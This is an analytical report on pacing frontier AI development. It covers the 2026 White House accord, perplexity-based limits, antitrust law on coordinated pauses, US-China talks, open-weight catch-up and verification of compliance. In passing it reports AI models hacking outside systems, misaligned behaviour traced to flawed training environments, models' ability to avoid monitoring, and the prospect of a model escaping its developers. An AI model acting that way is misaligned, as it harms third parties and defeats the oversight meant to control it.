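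The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the most impressive signatories. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed it with President Trump on September 29. It covers more than AI far beyond human ability, because Trump now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the other three layers.

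The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed it less than two weeks after news reports that he had pushed back against a coordinated slowdown. Signing didn't require him to change his mind, because a company can meet every term of the accord and still release models as quickly as it likes. However, the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could use those meetings to discuss stronger commitments.

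OpenAI made its proposal in two parts. On November 22, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

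Altman has described to his employees three pacing proposals that the industry has discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. The newsletter predicts that it will be difficult to get all the frontier developers to agree on one. The dispute over how to measure a model may be one reason.

### Perplexity as a speedometer

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model is given the start of a sentence and predicts the next three words, one at a time. It assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the words that actually follow. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that assigned each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

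Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss. They measure it after pretraining, when the model has learned only to predict text. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text has risen from about 37% to at least 45%. This is the difference between a fluent chatbot and models that solve open problems in mathematics, though the improvement looks modest.

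*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that other methods mainly put that intelligence to use. A measure of prediction could therefore track general progress at every company, however much of the research AI does. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, where a model typically gives the text that actually comes next a probability of about 50%, but he does not know what those abilities will be. Publishing OpenAI's scores helped competitors see where the company stood, but he thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

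A limit on perplexity has one advantage over a limit on training compute, which is that it would not loosen as training methods improve. Better methods let a developer build a stronger model with the same compute, so a fixed compute limit allows more capability every year. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, gives a similar reason for preferring perplexity to compute alone: much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute.

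Comparing companies is harder because models predict tokens, which are often shorter than words, and each company cuts text into tokens differently. If a second model cut the three words in the example into six tokens and gave the whole phrase the same probability of 1/64, its perplexity would be the sixth root of 64, or 2, so it would look twice as good without predicting the text any better. Davidmanheim (2026) says in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit per token would stop Anthropic first. OpenAI employees quickly answered that they had not made a specific proposal and that the difference was easy to adjust for. They are probably right about the adjustment, since companies could calculate the score per character instead.

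A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining, not what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores despite being almost three years apart. A perplexity limit during those years would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability scale. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable, scoring 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5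 first.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to cheat, because a developer could adjust its training at almost no cost so that the loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

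Anthropic has an interest in rejecting a measure that its rival chose, especially one that might stop Anthropic first. But Mowshowitz, who works for neither company, had already made the same objection about reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's own scores support it. Pachocki proposed "other measurements" alongside perplexity, so the companies may disagree less than the exchange suggests. Kaplan wants to track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to avoid monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, although a developer could probably manipulate them too, for example by making little effort to bring out a model's abilities during a test.

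Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, objects to any agreement that only forbids models above a certain capability, because better training methods would accumulate while the limit was in place. He would rather limit compute, and his second choice is "deployment lags", or delays before developers can put finished models to use. These lags are the closest thing to a deployment slowdown that anyone in the exchange suggests. He also says it is crucial to limit AI research, so the delays would presumably have to cover internal use.

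### Why competitors may not simply agree to wait

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, including price fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal "per se", meaning courts condemn them without asking why the companies made them. Companies that coordinated a pause would be promising their rivals to hold products back, so Felstead, who works on antitrust at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a court might condemn the pause per se.

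A joint release delay looks even more like an ordinary cartel than a joint research pause does. The companies would be withholding finished products that customers want to buy, and customers could estimate what the delay had cost them. The delay would also raise the value of the older models still on sale.

Good intentions might not protect companies from antitrust law if they agree to a pause. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from them. But the companies' lawyers still have to consider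 years of litigation, class actions and triple damages. The inspections, notifications and penalties that make a pause more likely to hold are also excellent evidence of an illegal agreement.

European law is similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That case concerned technical development, so European companies cannot assume that only price fixing is illegal.

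Article 101 makes an exception for agreements that improve products or promote technical or economic progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary and enough competition remains. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to let washing-machine manufacturers stop making and importing their least efficient models. AI companies could argue that a short, narrow delay for safety testing deserves the same treatment. A general six-month delay by every leading developer would be harder to defend, because it would leave little competition at the frontier.

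The simplest solution in either place is a law that requires the delay. Felstead writes that the antitrust problem would largely disappear if Congress required developers to stop when a model passed a dangerous threshold, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. A government order with a proper legal basis could do the same. Informal encouragement protects companies much less. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price fixing because officials had known of it and tacitly approved. So the White House accord probably doesn't protect companies that use its regular meetings to agree on release dates. The government's request to OpenAI in June was different, because OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 without any agreement with a rival.

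Congress could also pass a narrow antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act offers some precedent. The US government used it during the pandemic in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate with protection from antitrust claims. An exemption for AI would have to specify which models and activities it covered, who supervised the companies, and when it expired. It would also have to protect companies from lawsuits by states and private customers, and it would not protect them from the European Commission. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are reviewing their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead would like it to address safety. But guidance only explains how federal officials mean to enforce the law, so states and customers could still sue.

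OpenAI says it will work with other frontier developers with or without government support, according to ABC News. Even without that support, the companies can probably share test methods and information about dangerous behaviour, but a binding agreement on when to release models is much riskier.

### Four ways to pause together

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a detailed scheme in which developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work on it and the other developers are told, so that they can pause work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the danger and look for ways to reduce it, and developers resume after meeting agreed safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions, which differ mainly in what makes a developer pause.

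| Version | How it works | Why a company would stop | US antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each company decides for itself after a failed test | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Companies promise each other to pause under set conditions | The agreement, and fear that rivals will stop keeping it | High; possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Companies hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails | Its contract with the auditor | Lower, but still substantial |
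| Legal requirement | The law requires tests, and a pause after a failure | Legal penalties | Very low |

Firms could pause voluntarily now, and OpenAI's interruptions this year came close to this, except that no rival stopped as well. A pausing agreement would cover rivals but may be impossible to enforce. Article 101 makes prohibited agreements void, and American courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts. A company that broke the agreement could therefore argue that it never owed the penalty. If that argument succeeded, the payoff for racing alone would return to 4.

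With a mutual auditor, the companies make no direct promises to each other. Each signs its own contract with the auditor, which decides when a test result requires a pause. Felstead considers this more defensible, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market. The auditor would also need enough independence to stop several of its clients at once, which would be difficult for a business that they pay.

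Only a legal requirement both penalises every firm that races ahead and removes most of the antitrust risk. It also takes the longest to arrange and applies only within the legislature's jurisdiction. A sensible course might be to start with voluntary tests and a common auditor to gather information, then specify in law when a failed test requires a pause.

All four versions create bad incentives. A company that finds a dangerous capability has to stop, so it may prefer not to look hard. Under an agreement that stops everyone, a company that is behind might welcome a failure by the leader. Standard tests and outside testers would help with both problems.

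The scheme as written would interrupt research, but firms or legislators could adapt it to pause only releases. After a failed test, every developer would hold back models of similar capability from general sale while continuing research under security controls. The delay would help with a flaw in banking software that companies can repair in two months, but would do little about a model that is already dangerous inside the laboratory.

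### Safety or self-interest?

When Amodei called in June for the government to block dangerous AI, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted two accusations. One was that Anthropic wanted strict rules to protect its dominance, a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulators to serve its interests. The other was that Anthropic used frightening scenarios as marketing, since saying a product might end the world makes it sound powerful.

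Karpf more carefully objects to relying on the leader of the race to decide how fast everyone should go. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. But Anthropic was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion while Amodei wrote about slowing down, and it did not delay its share sale. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

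OpenAI's reported conduct is evidence against trusting AI firms to police themselves. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the White House accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI made its largest safety changes after those attacks became public.

Amodei answers accusations of hype and regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit" and has several times given up revenue or a large part of its lead. The six-week training delay is one example, although outsiders can't measure how much revenue or lead Anthropic lost. Altman also defends pacing. He accepts that monitoring and safety checks have significant costs, but says that competitive pressure does not justify recklessness.

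A rule's design is better evidence of whom it helps than its proposer's motives. An expensive licence favours large companies, because a small developer has to pay the same lawyers and auditors out of much less revenue. A freeze on all new releases favours whoever has the best model on sale when it begins. A capability limit hurts the leader first and gives the others time to catch up. A wait that applies only to models beyond the current frontier does the same, so Anthropic would often be the company waiting under Amodei's speed limit. That weakens the simple charge of regulatory capture, though Anthropic could still benefit if the details of the law suited its way of working.

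Opponents of a slowdown have interests too. A company that is behind, as Meta is, has good commercial reasons to reject an agreement that might keep it behind. Zuckerberg may also sincerely believe that companies can make their models safe without an agreement.

Felstead wants companies to be able to coordinate on safety but opposes giving them a general exemption from antitrust law. He would allow only a narrow mechanism with conditions to prevent ordinary collusion. Karpf's objection is strongest against limits that companies write, check and enforce themselves, and much weaker against a public law with independent inspectors and penalties, even if Anthropic was the first to ask for one.

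## Why is it hard for countries to agree?

A national law can make every developer in one country wait, but it cannot bind developers abroad. Governments therefore face much the same temptation to race as the two firms in the game, and no regulator can fine the United States or China for racing. The two countries also want different things from AI, so how much each would give up under an agreement depends on which stage it slows.

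### What each side would give up

China has made rapid adoption of AI an official goal. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, issued the "AI Plus" guideline, which promotes AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its target for 2027 is a "penetration rate" above 70% for new smart devices and AI agents, as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The target for 2030 is over 90%, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025).

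The United States Studies Centre, at the University of Sydney, notes that China gave no guidance on how to measure penetration, so these numbers might include phones with an AI assistant that the owner never opens. Still, officials across China now have a reason to get AI into use quickly, and agreeing to slow adoption would mean publicly abandoning the plan's main figures.

The United States puts more emphasis on staying ahead, but it also wants rapid adoption, preferably of American products. The Trump administration's main AI policy document, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It also says that large organisations adopt AI too slowly, especially in healthcare, and proposes exporting packages of American chips, models and applications to allies.

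Export controls on chips serve the same aim. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It loosened the rules in December 2025, when Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. It tightened them again in November 2026, just before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

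Judging by these policies, it is roughly true that China would lose more from slower adoption and the United States would lose more from halted research. But this comparison overlooks the difference between delaying a release and limiting adoption.

| Measure | Main cost to the United States | Main cost to China |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month delay of new releases | Lost sales of the newest closed models | Slower spread of its open-weight models abroad |
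| Limits on adoption | Less revenue to repay huge investments | Direct conflict with the 2027 and 2030 targets |
| Ceiling on training | Loss of its lead, and of the growth investors have paid for | Loss of the chance to overtake |

A release delay would mostly affect American companies, because they have the newest closed models. China could probably still meet its 2027 AI Plus target with models already available, since a factory that has never used an AI agent doesn't need the latest one. Rules on adoption, such as a licence for each use or a requirement that a person approve each decision, would do much more damage to AI Plus.

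How a research halt would affect each country depends on its design. If every developer stopped training on the same day, the American lead would last as long as the halt. If governments instead set a ceiling at the current frontier, Chinese developers could keep training until they reached it, probably within months. China would presumably insist on the ceiling, under which the United States would lose its lead. China also has fewer advanced chips than the United States, and a halt would let it move chips from training larger models to running existing ones for the offices and factories that AI Plus targets.

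China has the most to lose from limits on adoption, while the United States would probably lose more than China from either a release delay or a training ceiling. This makes an even exchange difficult, because the United States would see a deal that slowed only releases as helping Chinese competitors, and China would see limits on adoption alone as a threat to its economic plan.

Amodei proposes starting without China. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, says he wants democratic countries to coordinate while the United States tightens chip controls and better protects its companies' technology from Chinese laboratories. A larger lead would give companies outside China more room to slow down. But if the lead is three months and the coalition waits six, it will spend the last three months behind China, at least in the models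 its citizens can use.

Tighter controls could also make a later agreement with China harder. Asia Times describes a Chinese consensus that more controls will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. That view may be partly bravado, since a chip shortage does slow Chinese laboratories today. But if China builds a chip industry that does not depend on Nvidia, TSMC or ASML, the United States and its allies will lose their best means of pressure. A government that cannot buy the best chips also has reason to suspect that a proposal to slow down is another attempt to keep it behind.

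Both governments say they want people to stay in control of AI, and neither would benefit from a system that escaped its developers. That shared interest supports an agreement on accidents much more clearly than one on pace. Supporters of a research halt would say that comparing what countries would give up is irrelevant, because a country that wins a race to uncontrollable AI gains nothing. If that premise is right, both governments should accept almost any even-handed limit. Neither has acted as if it accepts the premise, and Geo News reports that several Republicans, including House Speaker Mike Johnson, fear regulation could let China win.

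### The diplomacy of 2026

American and Chinese officials held the first AI dialogue under their trade consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quotes China's commerce ministry. At talks before Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

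The visit produced two written commitments. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes a White House fact sheet saying that the countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and would hold the next exchange by November. They also agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents, but the fact sheet does not define an incident.

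China published almost the same text as the White House. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, and the most visible difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where China's State Council wrote "AI". The matching texts are good evidence that the governments agreed on these two points. But they agreed only to talk, and neither text requires a government to delay a model, inspect a developer or even answer a particular question. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

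American officials quickly set limits on where the talks could lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (2026). Stan also reports that the United States had already decided to press members of the G20, a group of large economies, not to create new AI oversight bodies. In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, instead called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He did not propose a limit on the speed of development or adoption.

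The leaders repeated these positions on November 19 in Shenzhen, where they attended a summit of Pacific economies. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). After their meeting, Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but he gave no details.

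The most specific result of the Shenzhen talks exists only as a spoken claim. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

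None of this slows the deployment of AI. The incident channel could help a later agreement, because a warning that one country's model had escaped could lead the other to hold back a similar model. The governments would first have to decide what they must report and how soon.

On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement on AI, called the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

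These guardrails do not limit the pace of deployment either. The one about bad actors comes closest. In Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript of the prime minister's evidence to a parliamentary committee, Burnham says developers should concentrate their models "in the hands of good actors". That could justify restricting who gets a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but a developer could do this and still release new models every month.

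Burnham's own evidence suggests that more than better reporting is needed. He read the committee a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government. The institute believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Better reporting would help governments notice this happening, but would not stop it unless someone had the power to act on the reports.

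The compact also needs backing from countries that have shown little interest in it. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead this effort but needs the support of the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so American opposition could reduce the compact to a statement of principles. Burnham fairly describes the guardrails as the start of a conversation.

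### Countries that would wait for other people's models

Most countries have no frontier AI developer. If the United States and China agreed to slow deployment, people in these other countries would have to wait for models that foreign companies had already finished, because foreign governments had decided the delay was justified.

The European Union has mixed interests. A release delay would give its regulators more time to finish the overdue technical standards for the AI Act. But the EU also wants faster adoption. It aims for 75% of European companies to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. Eurostat, its statistics office, found that only 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. European leaders worry about falling behind, so they would probably prefer a delay that did not apply to existing models.

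The EU has more influence than its lack of leading developers suggests. It can set conditions for selling AI to about 450 million people, although trading partners might challenge a ban on imports. It is also home to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. But Europe's best-known AI developer, Mistral in Paris, publishes the weights of many of its models, so an agreement that restricted open-weight releases would hurt one of the few European companies trying to compete.

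Depending on foreign closed models also has risks, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June showed. A country that fears a repeat has good reason to keep a capable open-weight model on its own servers, where nobody can recall it. Any agreement that required such countries to give up new open-weight models would therefore have to include reliable access to closed ones.

Poorer countries have an even stronger complaint, because they would face a delay without having built the systems that made it necessary. AI may also be worth more where experts are scarce. A pupil who has no tutor can benefit from a chatbot even if it is worse than a good teacher. In a 2024 World Bank trial in Nigeria, secondary school pupils used a chatbot based on GPT-4, with guidance from teachers, in after-school sessions over six weeks. They scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than pupils outside the programme, which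 is a large gain for such a short course.

GPT-4 was more than a year old at the time of the trial. A six-month delay for each new frontier model would not have affected those pupils, because schools could still have used GPT-4. Rules that slowed adoption in schools or removed cheap open-weight models would have harmed them much more. Delaying new models would do more harm if later ones brought better medicines or crops.

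A release delay could also leave poorer countries less safe than richer ones. Microsoft and Anthropic's other early partners for Mythos could repair their own systems first. A hospital in Nairobi benefits when Microsoft fixes software the hospital uses, but nobody might check the locally written program that holds its patients' records. The hospital would need early access, or help from someone who has it, to gain as much from the delay as the partners.

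These countries can also turn to another supplier. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. If an American-led coalition asked them to wait and offered nothing in return, Chinese developers would find willing customers. If China joined the slowdown, poorer countries would have less choice and a stronger complaint that others had decided for them.

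### What a military exemption would undo

Governments would probably exempt their armed forces and intelligence agencies from any slowdown. The EU's AI Act already excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The United States and China have much more at stake, and neither would readily let foreign inspectors learn which models its military uses.

The understanding that Bessent described would hardly change this. A general could keep a human involved in every attack and still adopt AI as fast as possible for intelligence, planning and logistics. A 2012 Pentagon directive already required human judgment over the use of force by autonomous weapons, so the promise may require little change from the United States. The promise could still prevent a terrible mistake, and restricting one dangerous use is easier than slowing every use.

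An exemption for intelligence agencies would do the most damage in cybersecurity. Suppose the United States and China both delay public releases by six months but let their intelligence agencies use new models immediately. An American agency could spend the delay using a new model to find flaws in foreign software, while foreign banks couldn't use that model to find and repair them. Chinese agencies could do the same to American banks. For the banks, this would be worse than a general release, which would at least give attackers and defenders the model on the same day.

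Under the American framework, officials can already have a model for up to 30 days before its wider release, and foreign governments cannot easily tell whether they only test it. Agencies could reduce the danger by reporting every software flaw they find to the software's maker. They would probably resist, since they sometimes keep flaws secret to use against targets.

The military exemption would also weaken limits on research. Once a developer has trained a general model, the same weights can be used to write software for a bank or plan a cyberattack. If a military could order new models during a training halt, its contractors would keep their research teams and chips busy, and their staff would carry what they learned into civilian work. A developer facing a long release delay would also have more reason to seek defence contracts, because only the armed forces would be allowed to buy its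 latest model.

Each country would also have to guess how much the other was doing under the exemption. If China reserved a tenth of its AI chips for military use, American officials might suspect the real share was half and expand their own programme to be safe. Chinese officials would then have a reason to do the same. An exemption for specific, declared systems would cause less suspicion than one for "national security" in general, but governments would find it harder to accept.

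With armed forces exempt, a slowdown could still give schools, hospitals and employers time to adapt, because they do not compete with armies. It would do less to prevent a dangerous race between states, because armed forces are the institutions most likely to race.

### How long before an open model catches up?

Delaying the release of closed models works only until someone publishes an open-weight model that is about as good. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3, 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. On October 16, Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

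These estimates can all be right, because they measure different abilities. Raschka used benchmark scores from the firm Artificial Analysis, which cover general abilities such as reasoning and coding. Developers of open-weight models know which of these benchmarks customers look at and can train for similar tasks. Breaking into a computer system is harder to imitate because it often takes a long series of steps, and one mistake can ruin the attempt. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%, they look almost equal on a test of single steps. Over 50 steps, the first succeeds about 61% of the time and the second about 36%.

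Safeguards may also widen the gap in cybersecurity. Fable 5, for example, sends risky questions to a weaker model, so competitors can learn less about hacking from its answers than about ordinary programming. Timing may also matter, because the two estimates were made seven weeks apart and one strong new release could change either by a month or more.

The lag between closed models and their open-weight equivalents limits what a release delay can achieve. Suppose American companies hold back their new models for six months while open-weight developers continue at their usual speed. On general tasks, an open equivalent would appear after about three months, so the last three months of the delay would protect nobody from those abilities. In cybersecurity, the delay would remain effective for about the full six months, which is useful for patching software.

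But many open-weight developers build on the leaders' work through distillation. They write a large set of questions and tasks, collect a stronger model's answers, and train their own model to produce similar ones. Their model gains some of the stronger model's skill without the developers having to discover how to train that skill from scratch.

Distillation is cheap compared with a frontier training run. At $25 per million tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $50,000. In practice developers need more than this, and they still have to build a good model to train on the answers. A distilled model can also copy the style of an answer better than the reasoning behind it, but even partial copying can save months of experiments.

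In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Kratsios later accused Chinese entities, in a White House memo, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

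Anthropic competes with these companies and favours tighter controls on China, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious. Its figures are also counts of exchanges, which do not measure how much the Chinese models improved. But if MiniMax did switch to a new model within a day, it evidently thought the newest model's answers were valuable.

Delaying a closed model might therefore also delay its open equivalent. Suppose a Chinese developer can match a new American model three months after release by distilling it, but would need five months without distillation. If the American company holds the model back for six months, the open equivalent appears after five, so the delay works for five months, rather than the three the usual lag would suggest. If the Chinese developer would need eight months on its own, the delay works for the full six.

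How much longer the lag would become is uncertain. Chinese laboratories do strong research, read the same papers and can keep distilling older models. They can also use whichever frontier model comes out first, so one American company that released early would undo the effect of the others' delay. Restricted access has a similar weakness, because the more organisations get a model early, the more likely it is that someone's account will be used to supply answers to a competitor.

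A delay would also give open-weight developers time to catch up with the American models on sale, because Kimi's successors would keep improving while American companies held back their new models. Within about three months, a Chinese open-weight model could be the best available. Some customers would switch to it and might not come back, so the United States would lose even more from the delay.

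The United States would therefore be unlikely to accept a long release delay unless China stopped its developers from publishing comparable weights. China would need a new rule for this, because its registration system does not cover files that foreigners download. It would also have to restrain an open-weight industry that it has encouraged and whose models have gained users around the world. The United States would have to restrict Amazon and other American developers too, although its 2025 action plan encourages them to publish open-weight models.

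## How could compliance be checked?

Public release is the easiest stage of AI to check, because nobody can sell a model to the world in secret. A developer's internal use of its models is one of the hardest. Large training runs fall in between, since inspectors can find and count chips but can't easily tell what the chips are computing. A slowdown that limits only release would therefore need much less inspection than a research halt.

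### What each stage leaves visible

Customers, journalists and rivals notice a new model on the day it goes on sale, and a foreign government can buy access and test it. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the think tank RAND, points out that public products reveal nothing about private uses, such as disinformation campaigns or research inside a company. Tests of a product show how a model behaves, but not how its developer trained it.

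Outsiders would also need to know whether a product contains a model that its developer had promised to hold back. A hash, a short code that software calculates from a file, could help, because changing even one of a model's weights gives a different code. Suppose an agreement requires a six-month wait, and a developer deposits a new model's hash with inspectors on January 1. It may release the model with that hash from July 1. The inspectors never see the weights, and they don't have to find out when training ended, because the wait starts with the deposit.

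Anyone could calculate the hash of a published open-weight model. For a closed model, the developer's servers would need technology to prove which model was answering customers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated that this technology needed another one to four years of work. Developers also keep adjusting their models, so the rules would have to specify how much a model could change before the wait restarted.

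AI adoption shows up in sales, spending records and surveys, such as the Census Bureau's regular count of American firms that use AI. A regulator can also visit a hospital to see whether it uses an unlicensed diagnostic tool. But a foreign government would depend mostly on the other country's own statistics, and China has not said how it will measure its target for 2027. Scher and Thiergart think outsiders could roughly judge a country's widespread uses of AI from their effects on the economy, except in AI research and cyber operations, where even heavy use may be hard to detect.

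A large training run needs a lot of equipment and power. A cluster of 50,000 chips that each draw 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, uses 70 megawatts, roughly as much as 58,000 American homes. Satellites can see the construction of data centers and power lines, and chip suppliers know where they sent their chips. This evidence doesn't prove that the chips are training a model, since a cluster that serves customers has similar buildings and power lines.

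Internal use leaves much less evidence, because staff can run a new model on chips the company already has, without a launch, a customer or a new building. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, concludes that checking whether someone is creating a new AI is much easier than checking that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. Small experiments are at least as hard to observe as internal use.

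| What an agreement limits | What outsiders can see | What inspectors would still need to learn | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Launches, prices and published weights | Whether the product contains a held-back model | Low |
| Large training runs | Chips, buildings and power use | What the chips are computing | Moderate, with access to data centers |
| Adoption | Sales, surveys and licences | How much people really use AI, especially in government | Low for a regulator at home, high for a foreign government |
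| Internal use | Very little | Which model staff are using, and for what | High |
| Small-scale research | Almost nothing | What each experiment is for | Very high |

A release delay is the easiest limit to check, followed by a ceiling on very large training runs. Checking a limit on internal use, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, depends on having people inside the company, such as embedded evaluators, who can see what staff do.

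### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues looked for ways one state could check how another uses thousands of AI chips over several months, even if the other state is determined to hide a violation. Each state would first declare its large chip clusters and what it uses them for. Inspectors would then check that the declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, that the declared clusters do no other work, and that no undeclared clusters exist.

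The system is only as good as the weakest of these four checks. If inspectors had a 90% chance of noticing forbidden work at a known data center but only a 20% chance of finding an unknown one, a government planning a violation could avoid the stronger check by doing the work at an unknown one.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers, each of which could cover all four checks by itself if states built it fully.

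| Layer | What inspectors would observe | What states would have to build | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Very secure chips, and software to interpret the records | Chips' poor security record; flaws are hard to repair |
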